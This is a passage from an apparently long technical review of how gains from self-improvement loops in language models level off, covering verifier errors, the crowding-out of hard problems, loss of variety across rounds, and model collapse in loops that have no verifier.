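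Easy problems reduce the gains more gradually, by crowding hard problems out of the training data. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 3% of the time, ten attempts at each give about nine correct solutions to the first and usually none to the second. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) traces plateaus in filtered self-training to this kind of loss across four language models. Drawing more samples "alleviates performance plateaus", but only to some extent, and restoring the balance of hard problems helped when samples were few. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports the same imbalance in models that handle both images and text. The original problems were spread evenly over the difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the data the model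 generated and the hardest supplied almost none, and the imbalance grew with further rounds.

Gains can also run out when the set of problems is fixed, because the model eventually learns what it can from them. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) derives conditions under which moving to harder problems each round works better than training on a fixed mixture with the same budget. The difficulty levels must be moderately far apart, there must be enough samples, and the model must start from a suitable point. Presumably a large jump in difficulty leaves the model with no correct answers to learn from, while a tiny one teaches it little.

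Yi and colleagues show how a faulty verifier can make gains plateau and sometimes reverse. Their theorem covers linear regression, with a verifier that accepts data that look plausible under its own slightly wrong estimate of the truth. The accepted data are closer to the verifier's estimate than the model's unfiltered output is, so the model's estimate moves towards the verifier's and ends up there. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model that starts at 14 improves until its error is 1 and then stops. A model that starts at 8 passes through 10 on the way to 11, so its error falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 1. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets to 11 but not where it ends up. Yi and colleagues therefore predict that early gains "will plateau and may even reverse" unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

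They also trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by an outside verifier. The final pictures looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures, while the same loop without the verifier broke down. The verifier had knowledge that the generator lacked, so the improvement doesn't count against the information argument.

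The faulty-loop explanation is weakest on this point. A better verifier, real data and a well-chosen series of harder problems could also restart a stalled loop if the sharpening explanation is right, because each brings in something from outside. A defender of the faulty-loop explanation can also attribute any plateau to a fault that nobody has found yet. The repairs that help distinguish the two explanations are those that add no outside answers, such as rebalancing the problems, drawing more samples or keeping old data.

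### An illustration with odds

An invented loop can show how much the two explanations share. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of being right on every question. On 80% of the questions the verifier favours right answers, and each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5. On the other 20% it favours a wrong answer, and each round multiplies those odds by 2/3. In the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues, a fixed reward produces a constant multiplier when K is very large. Suppose also that training copies the filtered answers perfectly and that practice on one question has no effect on any other.

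| Round | Right on the 80% | Right on the 20% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 22.9% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 79.0% |

The gains shrink from 6 points in the first round to 3.8 in the fourth, and accuracy approaches 80%. By round ten, the model has absorbed nearly all of the verifier's judgements, including the mistaken ones. The verifier and the rest of the loop are no worse than they were in round one.

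Meanwhile, right answers become rarer on the remaining fifth of the questions. At the start, 32 attempts at one of those questions almost certainly include a right answer. After ten rounds they include one only 42% of the time, and after 20 rounds 1% of the time. Overall pass@32 therefore falls from 100% to 88% over the first ten rounds, while pass@1 climbs from 50% to 79%. Song and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the falling pass@k in their own loop, in which the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

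If a perfect answer key replaces the verifier at the start, accuracy tends to the share of questions that the model has some chance of answering correctly. Here that is every question, so accuracy tends to 100%. If the model had no chance on a tenth of the questions, accuracy would tend to 90%.

A better verifier therefore fixes the plateau at 80%, and the new plateau is the kind of ceiling the sharpening explanation predicts. But the fix has to be made early enough. If the answer key is introduced after round 20, there are almost no right answers left to keep on the remaining fifth, and a researcher who tried it then might wrongly conclude that the verifier had never been the problem.

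*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a less tidy simulation. A small model answers questions, and an imperfect verifier accepts or rejects each answer. When an answer is rejected, a teacher supplies the correct one, and the model trains on it. Mistakes that the verifier accepts never reach the training set. Over eight rounds, the error that users would see fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and stayed there, whereas with a perfect verifier it reached 0. This comparison exaggerates the effect on the model, because a perfect verifier stops every mistake before a user sees it. When the model trained only on questions whose answers were rejected, its own error ended at 0.304 with the imperfect verifier and 0.283 with the perfect one.

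### Observations that would tell them apart

The most direct test is whether later models solve any problems that the first model fails in a very large number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out this test for reinforcement learning, in which a checker rewards correct answers. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays at or below the original model's, training has only shifted probability among solutions the model could already produce. If later models solve previously unsolved problems with the same number of samples, training has extended the range of problems the model can solve.

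The number of samples matters here because a language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability. A model that gets each digit of a 100-digit sum right 90% of the time, independently, writes the whole answer correctly about once in 38,000 attempts. It would probably look incapable after 100 attempts but capable after a million. Some researchers have found that first-round models in filtered self-training could already solve the problems that were newly solved in later rounds, and that result depends on how many samples they drew.

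The two explanations also predict different results when the loop is repaired without adding outside answers. If the sharpening explanation is right, rebalancing the problems may preserve rare solutions but shouldn't create solutions to problems the first model never solves. On the faulty-loop explanation, pass@k at large k should rise as well. Nguyen (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, reports a notable rise in pass@k after focusing reinforcement learning on problems the original model seldom solved. Because that loop had an outside checker, the result is stronger evidence that the choice of problems was at fault than that a closed loop can improve.

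Song and colleagues also ran their loop with the true answers to separate the effect of a bad verifier from the other causes. If the gains stop just as early with perfect labels, accepted errors did not cause the plateau, and the remaining explanations are the fixed problem set, the loss of variety or a real ceiling.

Finally, when a loop keeps moving to harder problems without outside answers, the sharpening explanation predicts that it will stall near the hardest problems the first model sometimes solves, while the faulty-loop explanation predicts that it will continue as long as the errors stay small. Lee and colleagues' loop continued to harder problems, but its task was addition, where a single short rule covers every level of difficulty.

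## How gains have fallen from round to round

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which each round "depends on and amplifies prior results", so that progress accumulates. Most loops researchers have run on language models have improved the models for only a few rounds.

### Loops with an answer key

STaR's addition loop ran for 16 rounds in 2022, which gave some reason to expect long runs. A year later, Singh and colleagues applied filtered self-training to harder problems in a loop they call ReST-EM, and the gains ran out much sooner. Their larger model, PaLM 2-L, improved by 6.3 points on MATH, mostly in the first round. It scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third.

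On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the loop checks solutions with program tests instead of an answer key. The model's score on unseen APPS problems peaked after one round and fell after a second. Continuing the loop also lowered its score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. Accuracy on the training problems rose by about the same amount in every round, while accuracy on new problems levelled off or fell. Repeatedly sampling solutions to the same few thousand problems can fit the model to those particular problems. The filter doesn't remove half-memorised solutions, because they still pass the tests. APPS has 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH, which would explain why its scores fell first.

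The third round's gain of 0.9 points on MATH is also close to the smallest that the experiment could detect. With 5,000 test problems, chance alone shifts a score of 41% by about 0.7 points either way, and scores also vary between training runs. In a separate experiment, 4,000 practice problems gave a slightly lower score than 2,000, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of this variation between runs. They did not repeat their runs to measure it because of the cost.

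Repeating the loop helped more than drawing extra samples alone. When Singh and colleagues drew three times as many solutions from the original model and trained on all of them at once, the resulting model scored 40.3%, 1.6 points below the model trained over three rounds. A plausible reason is that the improved model finds solutions the original rarely finds, so samples from later rounds are more useful.

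Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, ran both loops again on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. Each model first trained on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. It then practised on several thousand more questions that had answers but no worked solutions.

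Averaged over the three sizes and two tasks, ReST-EM added 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. STaR, which keeps at most one solution per question, added 1.9 and 0.8 points and then lost 0.2. Each ReST-EM gain after the first was about 40% of the previous one. If that ratio held, all later rounds together would add about half a point. When Zhong and colleagues extended the runs to five rounds, scores for both methods rose and then declined.

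Like Singh and colleagues, they found that repeating the loop helps. One round with 30 samples per question reached 67.4%, while three rounds with ten samples per question in each reached 69.7%.

The filter probably contributed less than the full first-round gain. The starting model was trained on 1,000 examples, and the first round of ReST-EM used about 44,700, covering many more questions. Some of the 4.7-point gain may come from the larger training set. The next two rounds used 51,000 and 53,600 examples, so the training set grew much less.

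Gains also depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points, then 1.6, then lost 0.1, while the smallest model still gained 1.7 points in the third round. The larger model may have plateaued partly because the benchmark left it little room to improve. Its GSM8K score fell from 90.2% to 90.0% in the third round, a difference of three questions out of 1,320.

STaR did worst on MedQA's medical questions, where one round lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 38.1% to 36.0%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of the reasoning, but the four-option format may also have contributed. A model that either knows an answer or picks at random would score 38% by knowing about 17% of the answers and guessing another 21% correctly. More than half of the solutions that passed the filter would then be lucky guesses with worthless reasoning.

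### Repairing the filter

Zhong and colleagues found two defects in the loop. Hard questions produced few correct solutions, as in the studies of crowding-out. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 questions. Many of the solutions that passed also contained long repetitions, and training on repetitive solutions made the model less accurate and its answers longer.

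Their loop, HSIR, addresses both defects. It searches failed attempts for a point where the model had already reached the correct answer, cuts the attempt off there and asks for a final answer. Nearly 70% of the MedQA questions that the models had failed ten times had at least one such attempt, though with four options an attempt may sometimes name the correct one by luck. HSIR also discards correct solutions whose steps are too similar to one another.

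The repairs raised the scores but did little to sustain the gains. HSIR led ReST-EM by 2.0 points after the first round and by 1.6 after the third. Its own gains over the three rounds were 6.7, 1.5 and 0.7 points, shrinking at least as fast as ReST-EM's. This is some evidence against the faulty-loop explanation, since fixing two real defects raised the plateau without delaying it. HSIR also can't help with questions where no failed attempt ever reaches the answer, which Zhong and colleagues describe as beyond the model's current ability.

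A second version of HSIR uses preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect. It gained 8.4 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.2 in the third, which was the largest third-round gain in the study. Its gains also shrank over five rounds.

A model's score on one test can level off while its scores on others fall. Zhong and colleagues also ran IRPO, an older preference-training loop, on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.4%, 92.0% and 91.9% on GSM8K after the three rounds, but its accuracy on the medical questions went from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%. Some researchers call this combination self-improvement reversal. Part of the drop may come from the change of format, because the model had practised on open-answer problems and the medical questions are multiple-choice.

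IRPO continues training the previous round's model, so drift from the original can build up. Singh and colleagues had already compared this approach with restarting from the original model each round. The two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval. The preference version of HSIR also continues from the previous round's model, but its accuracy on the medical questions stayed at about 53.5% in all three rounds.

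### Models that check their own answers

A loop that relies on an answer key can only use questions with known answers. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models, which score their own answers and train on the results, so the loop can also use questions without a key. Song and colleagues report that these models' gains level off within a few rounds. In their own experiments, Song's group tracked both the score and the generation-verification gap in each round.

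Song and colleagues used four Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all without instruction training. Each model answered GSM8K problems, then wrote a short justification and a verdict of correct or incorrect for each of its answers. It trained on the answers it had judged correct, and the updated model repeated the process in the next round. The researchers also tried updating the model by reinforcement learning.

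Before training, the four models solved 53%, 64%, 70% and 75% of the problems. Filtering by their own verdicts raised these scores by 4.1, 1.8, 3.1 and 3.6 points. After two or three rounds, the gain from filtering was close to zero at every size. The largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but its gain shrank at a similar rate, so it did not get more useful rounds in these experiments. On MATH, the loop took four rounds to saturate.

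The form of the check mattered more than the size of the model. Song and colleagues also tested a quicker check, in which the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without justification and the probability of "Correct" serves as the score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the top-scoring answers produced a gap of 7.2 points, compared with 4.1 for written reviews, but the gap fell to almost nothing after one round. The quick check pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0 or 100%, whereas the written review raises accuracy slightly on most questions. With a more decisive verifier, the model therefore learns more of the verifier's judgements in the first round and has fewer left to learn in the second.

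Two of their other experiments suggest why the gap closes. When they paired a fixed verifier with stronger and stronger models, the gap shrank, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. The errors of a model that improves over the rounds also become harder to detect, and here the model is its own verifier. They also had models choose between pairs of answers in a knockout tournament. Each stage generally added less than the one before, because the wrong answers that survived were increasingly those that the verifier mistook for right ones.

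The loop also narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k on both GSM8K and MATH.

### Perfect labels and a stronger verifier

To test whether accepted wrong answers caused the fall, Song and colleagues reran the loop with fixed verifiers, using the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Pass@k no longer fell at large k when they filtered with the true answers, but it still fell when they filtered with the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model is much better at math, but on some questions it accepts a wrong answer, and the smaller model's outputs then concentrate on that answer.

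Singh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their filter was an answer key, and the trained PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original for every k they tested. The improvement was usually largest at k = 1.

Perfect labels therefore preserve the rare correct answers, at least in these two cases, but they don't prevent the plateau. ReST-EM had an answer key both times, and its gains still shrank to less than a point by the third round, so accepted errors can't be the whole reason that gains run out. More plausible explanations for the ReST-EM runs are overfitting to a fixed set of problems and the lack of any correct samples to keep on the hardest ones.

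A weak verifier can greatly limit a loop's gains. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles about small groups of people without showing it the answers. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds of self-checking, with the largest gain in the first, while a single round with the true answers reached 46.6%. Adding a final round with the true answers after the self-checked rounds brought accuracy to about 53%, so the model could evidently still learn when its own checking was no longer helping much. The loop used only puzzles with two or three people, but the model also improved on puzzles with four to eight, which it could not have done by merely memorising its training puzzles.

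### Loops with a teacher, references or peers

Gains also levelled off in a loop where small models learned from a much stronger one, even though such a teacher should remove the shortage of good answers. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve problems over several turns by writing code and searching the web. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the amplification in each round came from an outside model rather than from filtering the small models' own answers.

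The small student models first learned to copy the teacher's successful attempts, but afterwards they often got stuck repeating steps that had already failed. In each round, the student attempted every training question once, and training then pushed it towards the teacher's attempt and away from its own. The push was stronger when the student had repeated itself more than the teacher had, or had reached a different answer.

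Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 55.5% on MATH before the loop and 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after rounds one to four. The final drop is eight or nine problems out of 770, which could easily be due to chance. Cao and colleagues chose their training settings using scores on these same problems, which probably makes all the figures a little too high.

The teacher scored 90.4% on the same test, 28 points above the level where the student stopped improving. In terms of the inequality of Song and colleagues, the gap remained wide and the distillation error was just as large. A lack of outside information can't explain the plateau. The student may have been too small to absorb more, or it may have already learned all it could from the 3,000 training questions.

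The model also seems to have learned what it could about avoiding repetition in the first two rounds. Cao and colleagues scored how closely each step resembled an earlier one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact copy. The score fell from 0.68 to 0.35 over those two rounds and then stayed there. The loop was designed to fix repetition, and most of the gain in accuracy came while repetition was still falling.

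*FormulaSPIN* (2026) found a similar curve over more rounds when training a model to write spreadsheet formulas. It used self-play, in which a model trains against formulas it wrote itself, and filtered out those in which the model had little confidence. On a test set from outside the training domain, the share of formulas that exactly matched the reference rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds, then was 68.9% and 69.2% after the next two. The formulas that survived the filter were only slightly better than those the model wrote on the test, so the model could learn little from each round. *FormulaSPIN* recommends stopping after three or four rounds.

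The clearest exception to early saturation is an 11-billion-parameter model that judges other models' answers to questions about images. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports that it improved by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each of the next three. As the judge improved, the share of its generated training data that was good enough to keep rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. The larger supply of data may have kept the loop going, but it also grew fastest in the early rounds.

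In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three small models from different developers trained on one another's judgements. Gains gradually levelled off over five passes through the training data, which are not quite the same as rounds, and some models peaked before the fifth pass. On 500 MATH problems, the accuracy of the three models' majority vote rose from 25.8% to 30.9%. By then the best single model scored 33.8%, so the vote no longer amplified that model.

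### The loops compared

Gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy unless noted otherwise. The rows for Zhong and colleagues are averages across three model sizes and two tasks in the main three-round runs. The table omits game-playing loops, proof-finding loops, and loops in which the model writes its own problems.

| Loop | Model | Verifier | Rounds run | Best round | First round's gain | Last round's gain |
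|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM on MATH, Singh and colleagues | PaLM 2-L | Answer key | 3 | 3 | Most of a total of 6.3 | +0.9 |
| ReST-EM on APPS, Singh and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* and PaLM 2-L | Program tests | At least 2 | 1 | Most of the gain | A loss |
| STaR, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 7 billion | Answer key | 3 | 2 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| ReST-EM, Zhong and colleagues | Same | Answer key | 3 | 3 | +4.7 | +0.7 |
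| IRPO, Zhong and colleagues | Same | Answer key | 3 | 3 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| HSIR, Zhong and colleagues | Same | Answer key, also applied to partial solutions | 3 | 3 | +6.7 | +0.7 |
| HSIR with preference training, Zhong and colleagues | Same | Same | 3 | 3 | +8.4 | +1.2 |
| Self-checking on GSM8K, Song and colleagues | Qwen-1.5, 7 to 72 billion | The model's own verdict | At least 3 | Levels off after 2 or 3 | Gap of 1.8 to 4.1 | Gap near 0 |
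| Image judge, *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* | 11 billion | Filters on its own synthetic data, including a majority vote | 4 | 4 | About 10% | About 3% |
| Self-play, *FormulaSPIN* | Formula-writing model | The model's own confidence | 6 | 6, by 0.1 | +5.7 over the first four rounds | +0.3 |
| Agent distillation, Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Comparison with GPT-4.1's attempts | 4 | 3 | +3.1 | −1.1 |

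In more than half of these rows, the last round was the best. Those loops were still improving, if only slightly, when the researchers stopped, so the table does not show where they would have peaked.

### Short runs on small models

In these runs, as in the invented ones, it is hard to tell whether the gains add up to a limit. The smallest model in the ReST-EM runs of Zhong and colleagues gained 4.6, 2.9 and 1.7 points. If each gain is 60% of the one before, the series runs 4.6, 2.8, 1.7. If the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it runs 4.6, 2.3, 1.5. The measured gains are closer to the first series, which adds up to a limit, but the two series never differ by more than about half a point, and chance could easily account for that.

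Researchers usually stop because further rounds take too much computation. Zhong and colleagues ran only one round on four other models because of limited computing resources. Cao and colleagues point out that every extra round needs new attempts from the student and another training run, so total computation grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They recommend one or two rounds, which is sensible for anyone who wants a good model without much computation, but it leaves few people with a practical reason to run a tenth round and publish the result.

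Most of these results come from small models and a few benchmarks. Apart from Google's PaLM 2, released in 2023, the largest model in the table has 72 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 12 billion. Most of the results are on GSM8K and MATH, which each have a fixed set of training problems that repeated rounds can exhaust. The finding that saturation doesn't depend on model size comes from one family of models on these two benchmarks, and the test of perfect labels used one model on one of them.

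Several of the comparisons also come from researchers proposing a rival method. Zhong and colleagues ran STaR, ReST-EM and IRPO as baselines for their own method, HSIR, with a fixed budget for generating data. A team trying to get the most out of ReST-EM might have chosen a larger practice set.

The addition loop of Lee and colleagues ran far longer than any loop in the table, but it used new problems in every round, whereas ReST-EM, STaR and HSIR reused the same questions. The short runs in the table may therefore be due as much to reusing a fixed set of questions as to repeated rounds in general.

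## Whether training on filtered samples uses up the variety later rounds need

A filter needs answers of differing quality, so the questions that help the next round most are those the model gets right only some of the time, and each successful round leaves fewer of them.

Preference training makes the shortage easy to see, because each training example pairs a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. Suppose the model answers each question ten times. A question it gets right half the time almost always yields a pair, but the chance falls to 65% at a success rate of 90% and to below 10% at 99%. Questions the model almost never solves yield pairs just as rarely. In the IRPO runs of Zhong and colleagues, the average number of training examples rose from 22,700 in the first round to 27,500 in the second, then fell to 20,500 in the third, as one would expect if wrong answers were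 becoming scarce.

Variety can also mean the range of ways a model solves a problem, such as its wording, equations and order of steps. A filter that checks only the final answer can work without this variety. But losing it could hurt later rounds, particularly on unfamiliar problems, because a model that knows one method per problem has nothing else to try when that method fails.

### Three training methods on four benchmarks

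In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured both accuracy and variety over repeated rounds of training with an answer key. They used three openly available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks).

Each model first trained on the reference solutions. It then generated 50 answers to every training problem, which were checked against the answer key. One version used filtered self-training, in which the model trained only on its correct answers. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one. A third alternated between the two. Every round continued from the previous round's model.

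The table gives accuracy after the initial training, then the best accuracy that any of the three methods reached.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 74.1 | 73.4 → 79.9 | 75.4 → 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 72.8 | 66.4 → 73.3 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 17.6 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 | 35.2 → 37.0 | 44.2 → 46.4 |

Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Wu and colleagues count the initial training as the first round, so the models had sampled and filtered only three or four times by then. The best scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best round by its score on the test problems.

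LLaMA-2-7B made the largest gain in the table, 12.3 points on GSM8K, but finished 19 points behind LLaMA3-8B. When more than half of a model's initial samples were right, the best training method was one of the two that used preference training. When half or fewer were right, plain filtered self-training was usually best, with Mistral-7B on MATH as the only exception in 12 cases. Wu and colleagues call this a preliminary pattern that needs more experiments.

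### What the added accuracy consisted of

For each later round of training Mistral-7B, Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that the current model solved but the model from the initial training did not, with each model giving its single most likely answer. They then gave the initial model up to 64 attempts at each of these problems, and it solved nearly all of them.

One GSM8K problem asks how many grams of chips someone with 200 calories left can eat, if a 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each. The right answer is 48, because 200 calories is four fifths of a 60-gram serving. An early version of the model mostly answered 1,050, though some of its samples gave 48. In later rounds the model mostly answered 48.

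So most of the added accuracy came from choosing better among answers the model could already produce, as the sharpening explanation predicts. The finding is stronger because the number of attempts was small, so it doesn't depend on answers that appear once in a million tries. But the CommonsenseQA result is weak evidence, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would miss the right one less than once in a million times.

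For the second test, which measured variety, Wu and colleagues drew 50 samples per problem in every round and scored the right and wrong answers separately. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, compared the meanings of whole answers using a model that turns sentences into vectors, and, for mathematics, calculated the share of equations that were unique. Variety fell on all three measures under all three training methods, among both right and wrong answers. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than filtered self-training did.

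For the third test, the models that had trained on GSM8K were tested on algebra problems from MATH, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell over the rounds for the two methods that included filtered self-training and rose for DPO. The gap between easy and hard problems widened under all three methods. Wu and colleagues use the term "self-improvement reversal" for cases where accuracy rises on the benchmark used for training while variety or performance on unfamiliar problems falls.

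They conclude that DPO's gain came from fitting simple problems at the expense of complex ones. Their measure can't establish that accuracy on complex problems fell, because it divides the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels by accuracy on the easiest. If a model went from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stayed at 10% on the hardest, the measure would rise from 75% to 80% even though the model got no worse at the hardest problems.

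### Whether reversal is inevitable

Wu and colleagues repeated the alternating loop on GSM8K with a larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Its accuracy declined after the fourth round and its answers became less varied, but its score on the MATH problems rose, unlike the smaller model's. They suggest that the ability to apply practice to unfamiliar problems may emerge with size. They tested this with only one model of that size and one training method, and they updated only a small set of added parameters to save computation.

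Results also depend on the details of the loop. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. With IRPO, it scored 23.7%, 22.6% and 22.5% over three successive rounds, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the preference version of HSIR, it scored 28.8%, 31.7% and 34.6%. Both loops continued from the previous round's model and trained on pairs of right and wrong answers, so neither feature always causes a reversal. Zhong and colleagues credit the solutions to hard questions that HSIR salvages, which they expect to make the training data more varied.

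### How easy problems take over the training set

Easy problems crowd hard ones out of the kept data, as described earlier, and the answers to the easy ones also become more alike. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) sorted GSM8K and MATH problems by how often Mistral-7B solved them and tracked variety over six rounds of preference training. Correct answers to the easiest problems lost 43.8% of their variety, while those to the hardest lost 19.7%. A training set can therefore grow while gaining less and less new material, because most of the additions are near-copies of solutions to easy problems.

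The five-round test by Zhong and colleagues indicates how much rebalancing helps, though it covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, and only the versions that train on right answers. STaR and ReST-EM were still improving in the third round of the main experiment, where they reached 38.5% and 45.5%. In the five-round test both eventually declined, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to overfitting on easy examples. HSIR was still improving in the fifth round.

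If the extended run began like the main one, rebalancing added one or two rounds of improvement, but the gains were very small. HSIR's gain had already fallen to 0.08 points in round three, which is one more right answer out of 1,273. Its score of 46.6% matched that of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the whole question set, which Zhong and colleagues treat as an upper bound for this kind of training. The preference version of HSIR exceeded that bound, reaching 50.9% after three rounds, so the limit depended partly on the training method.

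Salvaging hard questions can also produce too little variety. HSIR's accuracy was lower when it sampled seven endings instead of five for each failed attempt it had cut short. Zhong and colleagues explain that the extra solutions all open with the same reasoning, so they add little variety.

### Loops with no verifier

Many warnings about models trained on their own output concern a process that has distillation but no amplification. Companies train language models on text from the internet, which increasingly includes text written by earlier models. Researchers call this a self-consuming loop, and the resulting loss of quality or range model collapse. In this loop, no filter or search makes the training text better than what the last model would write unaided.

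Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, ran a small experiment in which a computer could check every output. They generated 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". They trained a language model with about 10.6 million parameters to write similar expressions, then trained a new model from scratch on a set that included the first model's output. They ran 50 rounds and never used the check to remove anything.

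When each new model trained only on the previous one's output, the share of true expressions still rose, from about 80% for the first model to 100% by round six. The rise did not depend on the expressions being true, because when Briesch and colleagues started from only false expressions, the share of false ones dipped and then climbed in the same way. When they started with half of each and ran the loop five times for ten rounds, one run moved quickly towards all true, another quickly towards all false, and a third slowly towards true, while the other two stayed balanced.

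A likely cause is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its more probable words when it is below 1. Briesch and colleagues set it to 0.8, which raises each probability to the power 1.25 before rescaling. If a model picks one of two words 60% of the time, and each new model copies the last one's output perfectly, that figure reaches about 98% after ten rounds, with no verifier checking whether the word is right.

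The training reduced variety, which the researchers measured as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, adjusted for length. With training on the newest output only, this measure fell steeply from the start, while the number of different expressions stayed stable until about round ten, so counting distinct expressions would have revealed the loss late. By round 21 the model wrote fewer than ten different expressions, and by round 39 it wrote only one.

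### Keeping old data

How fast variety fell depended on what the researchers did with earlier data.

| Training set in each round | Loss of variety after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the newest output | 100%, by round 39 |
| Previous set with a tenth replaced by new output | 68% |
| Equal shares of the original data and every round's output | 30% |
| Everything kept, all additions generated | About 36% |
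| Everything kept, a tenth of additions fresh | 22% |
| Everything kept, a quarter of additions fresh | About 11% |

"Fresh" here means new expressions from the original source. Each figure comes from one run of a very small model, but the pattern is clear enough. Keeping old data greatly slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. Briesch and colleagues expect every version to lose all its variety eventually, though they note that enough fresh data kept the loop stable in work on image generators.

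Keeping all the earlier data greatly reduces the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it entirely. In the simple model of Zenil and colleagues, 100 samples replace the data every round, and chance alone removes half the variety in 69 rounds. If the samples join a growing pool instead, they make up half of it after the first round, a third after the second and a quarter after the third. The variety lost to chance is proportional to the square of that share, so the pool loses 1/400 of its variety in the first round, then 1/900, then 1/1,600. These losses total less than 1%, however many rounds are run.

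A consistent bias, like the one from a low temperature, shifts the pool each round in proportion to the share of the pool that the round's samples make up. The shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum, so the bias keeps reducing variety, though more and more slowly. This would explain why the loop that kept everything but added no fresh data lost about a third of its variety, when chance alone should have removed almost none.

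In these loops, keeping old data bought dozens of rounds. But they were rounds of slower decline, since the loops had no verifier to improve the answers. (Lee and colleagues' addition loop, which kept gaining without a verifier, is an exception.)

### Several models trained on one another's output

A population of models might preserve variety better than one, because each model loses different things. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own share and then wrote continuations of passages from it. They pooled and shuffled all the continuations without filtering them, divided them equally among the copies for the next round of training, and repeated this for ten rounds.

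The models were scored by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. A single model was best after the initial training on real text because it had seen all of it, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The 16 models started with much worse scores because each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved over the rounds.

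Averaged over the rounds so far, the single model stayed ahead for three rounds with OPT models and for two with GPT-2 models. Over all ten rounds, using four models did best in both families. The best number of models also kept rising with more rounds, and with a version of OPT almost three times as large it was 16 after ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but barely changed which number of models did best.

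Hodel and West argue that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, whereas another model's text may contain something it lacks. Splitting the data among four models also means that each trains on a quarter as much generated text, which helps when that text is harmful. This second effect is harder to separate out, but Hodel and West's further tests suggest that the amount of data can't account for the whole difference.

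The experiment doesn't show how many extra rounds a population would add in a loop with a verifier. The closest evidence comes from the three small models described earlier, whose gains still levelled off within five passes through the data.

### Restoring variety in a filtered loop

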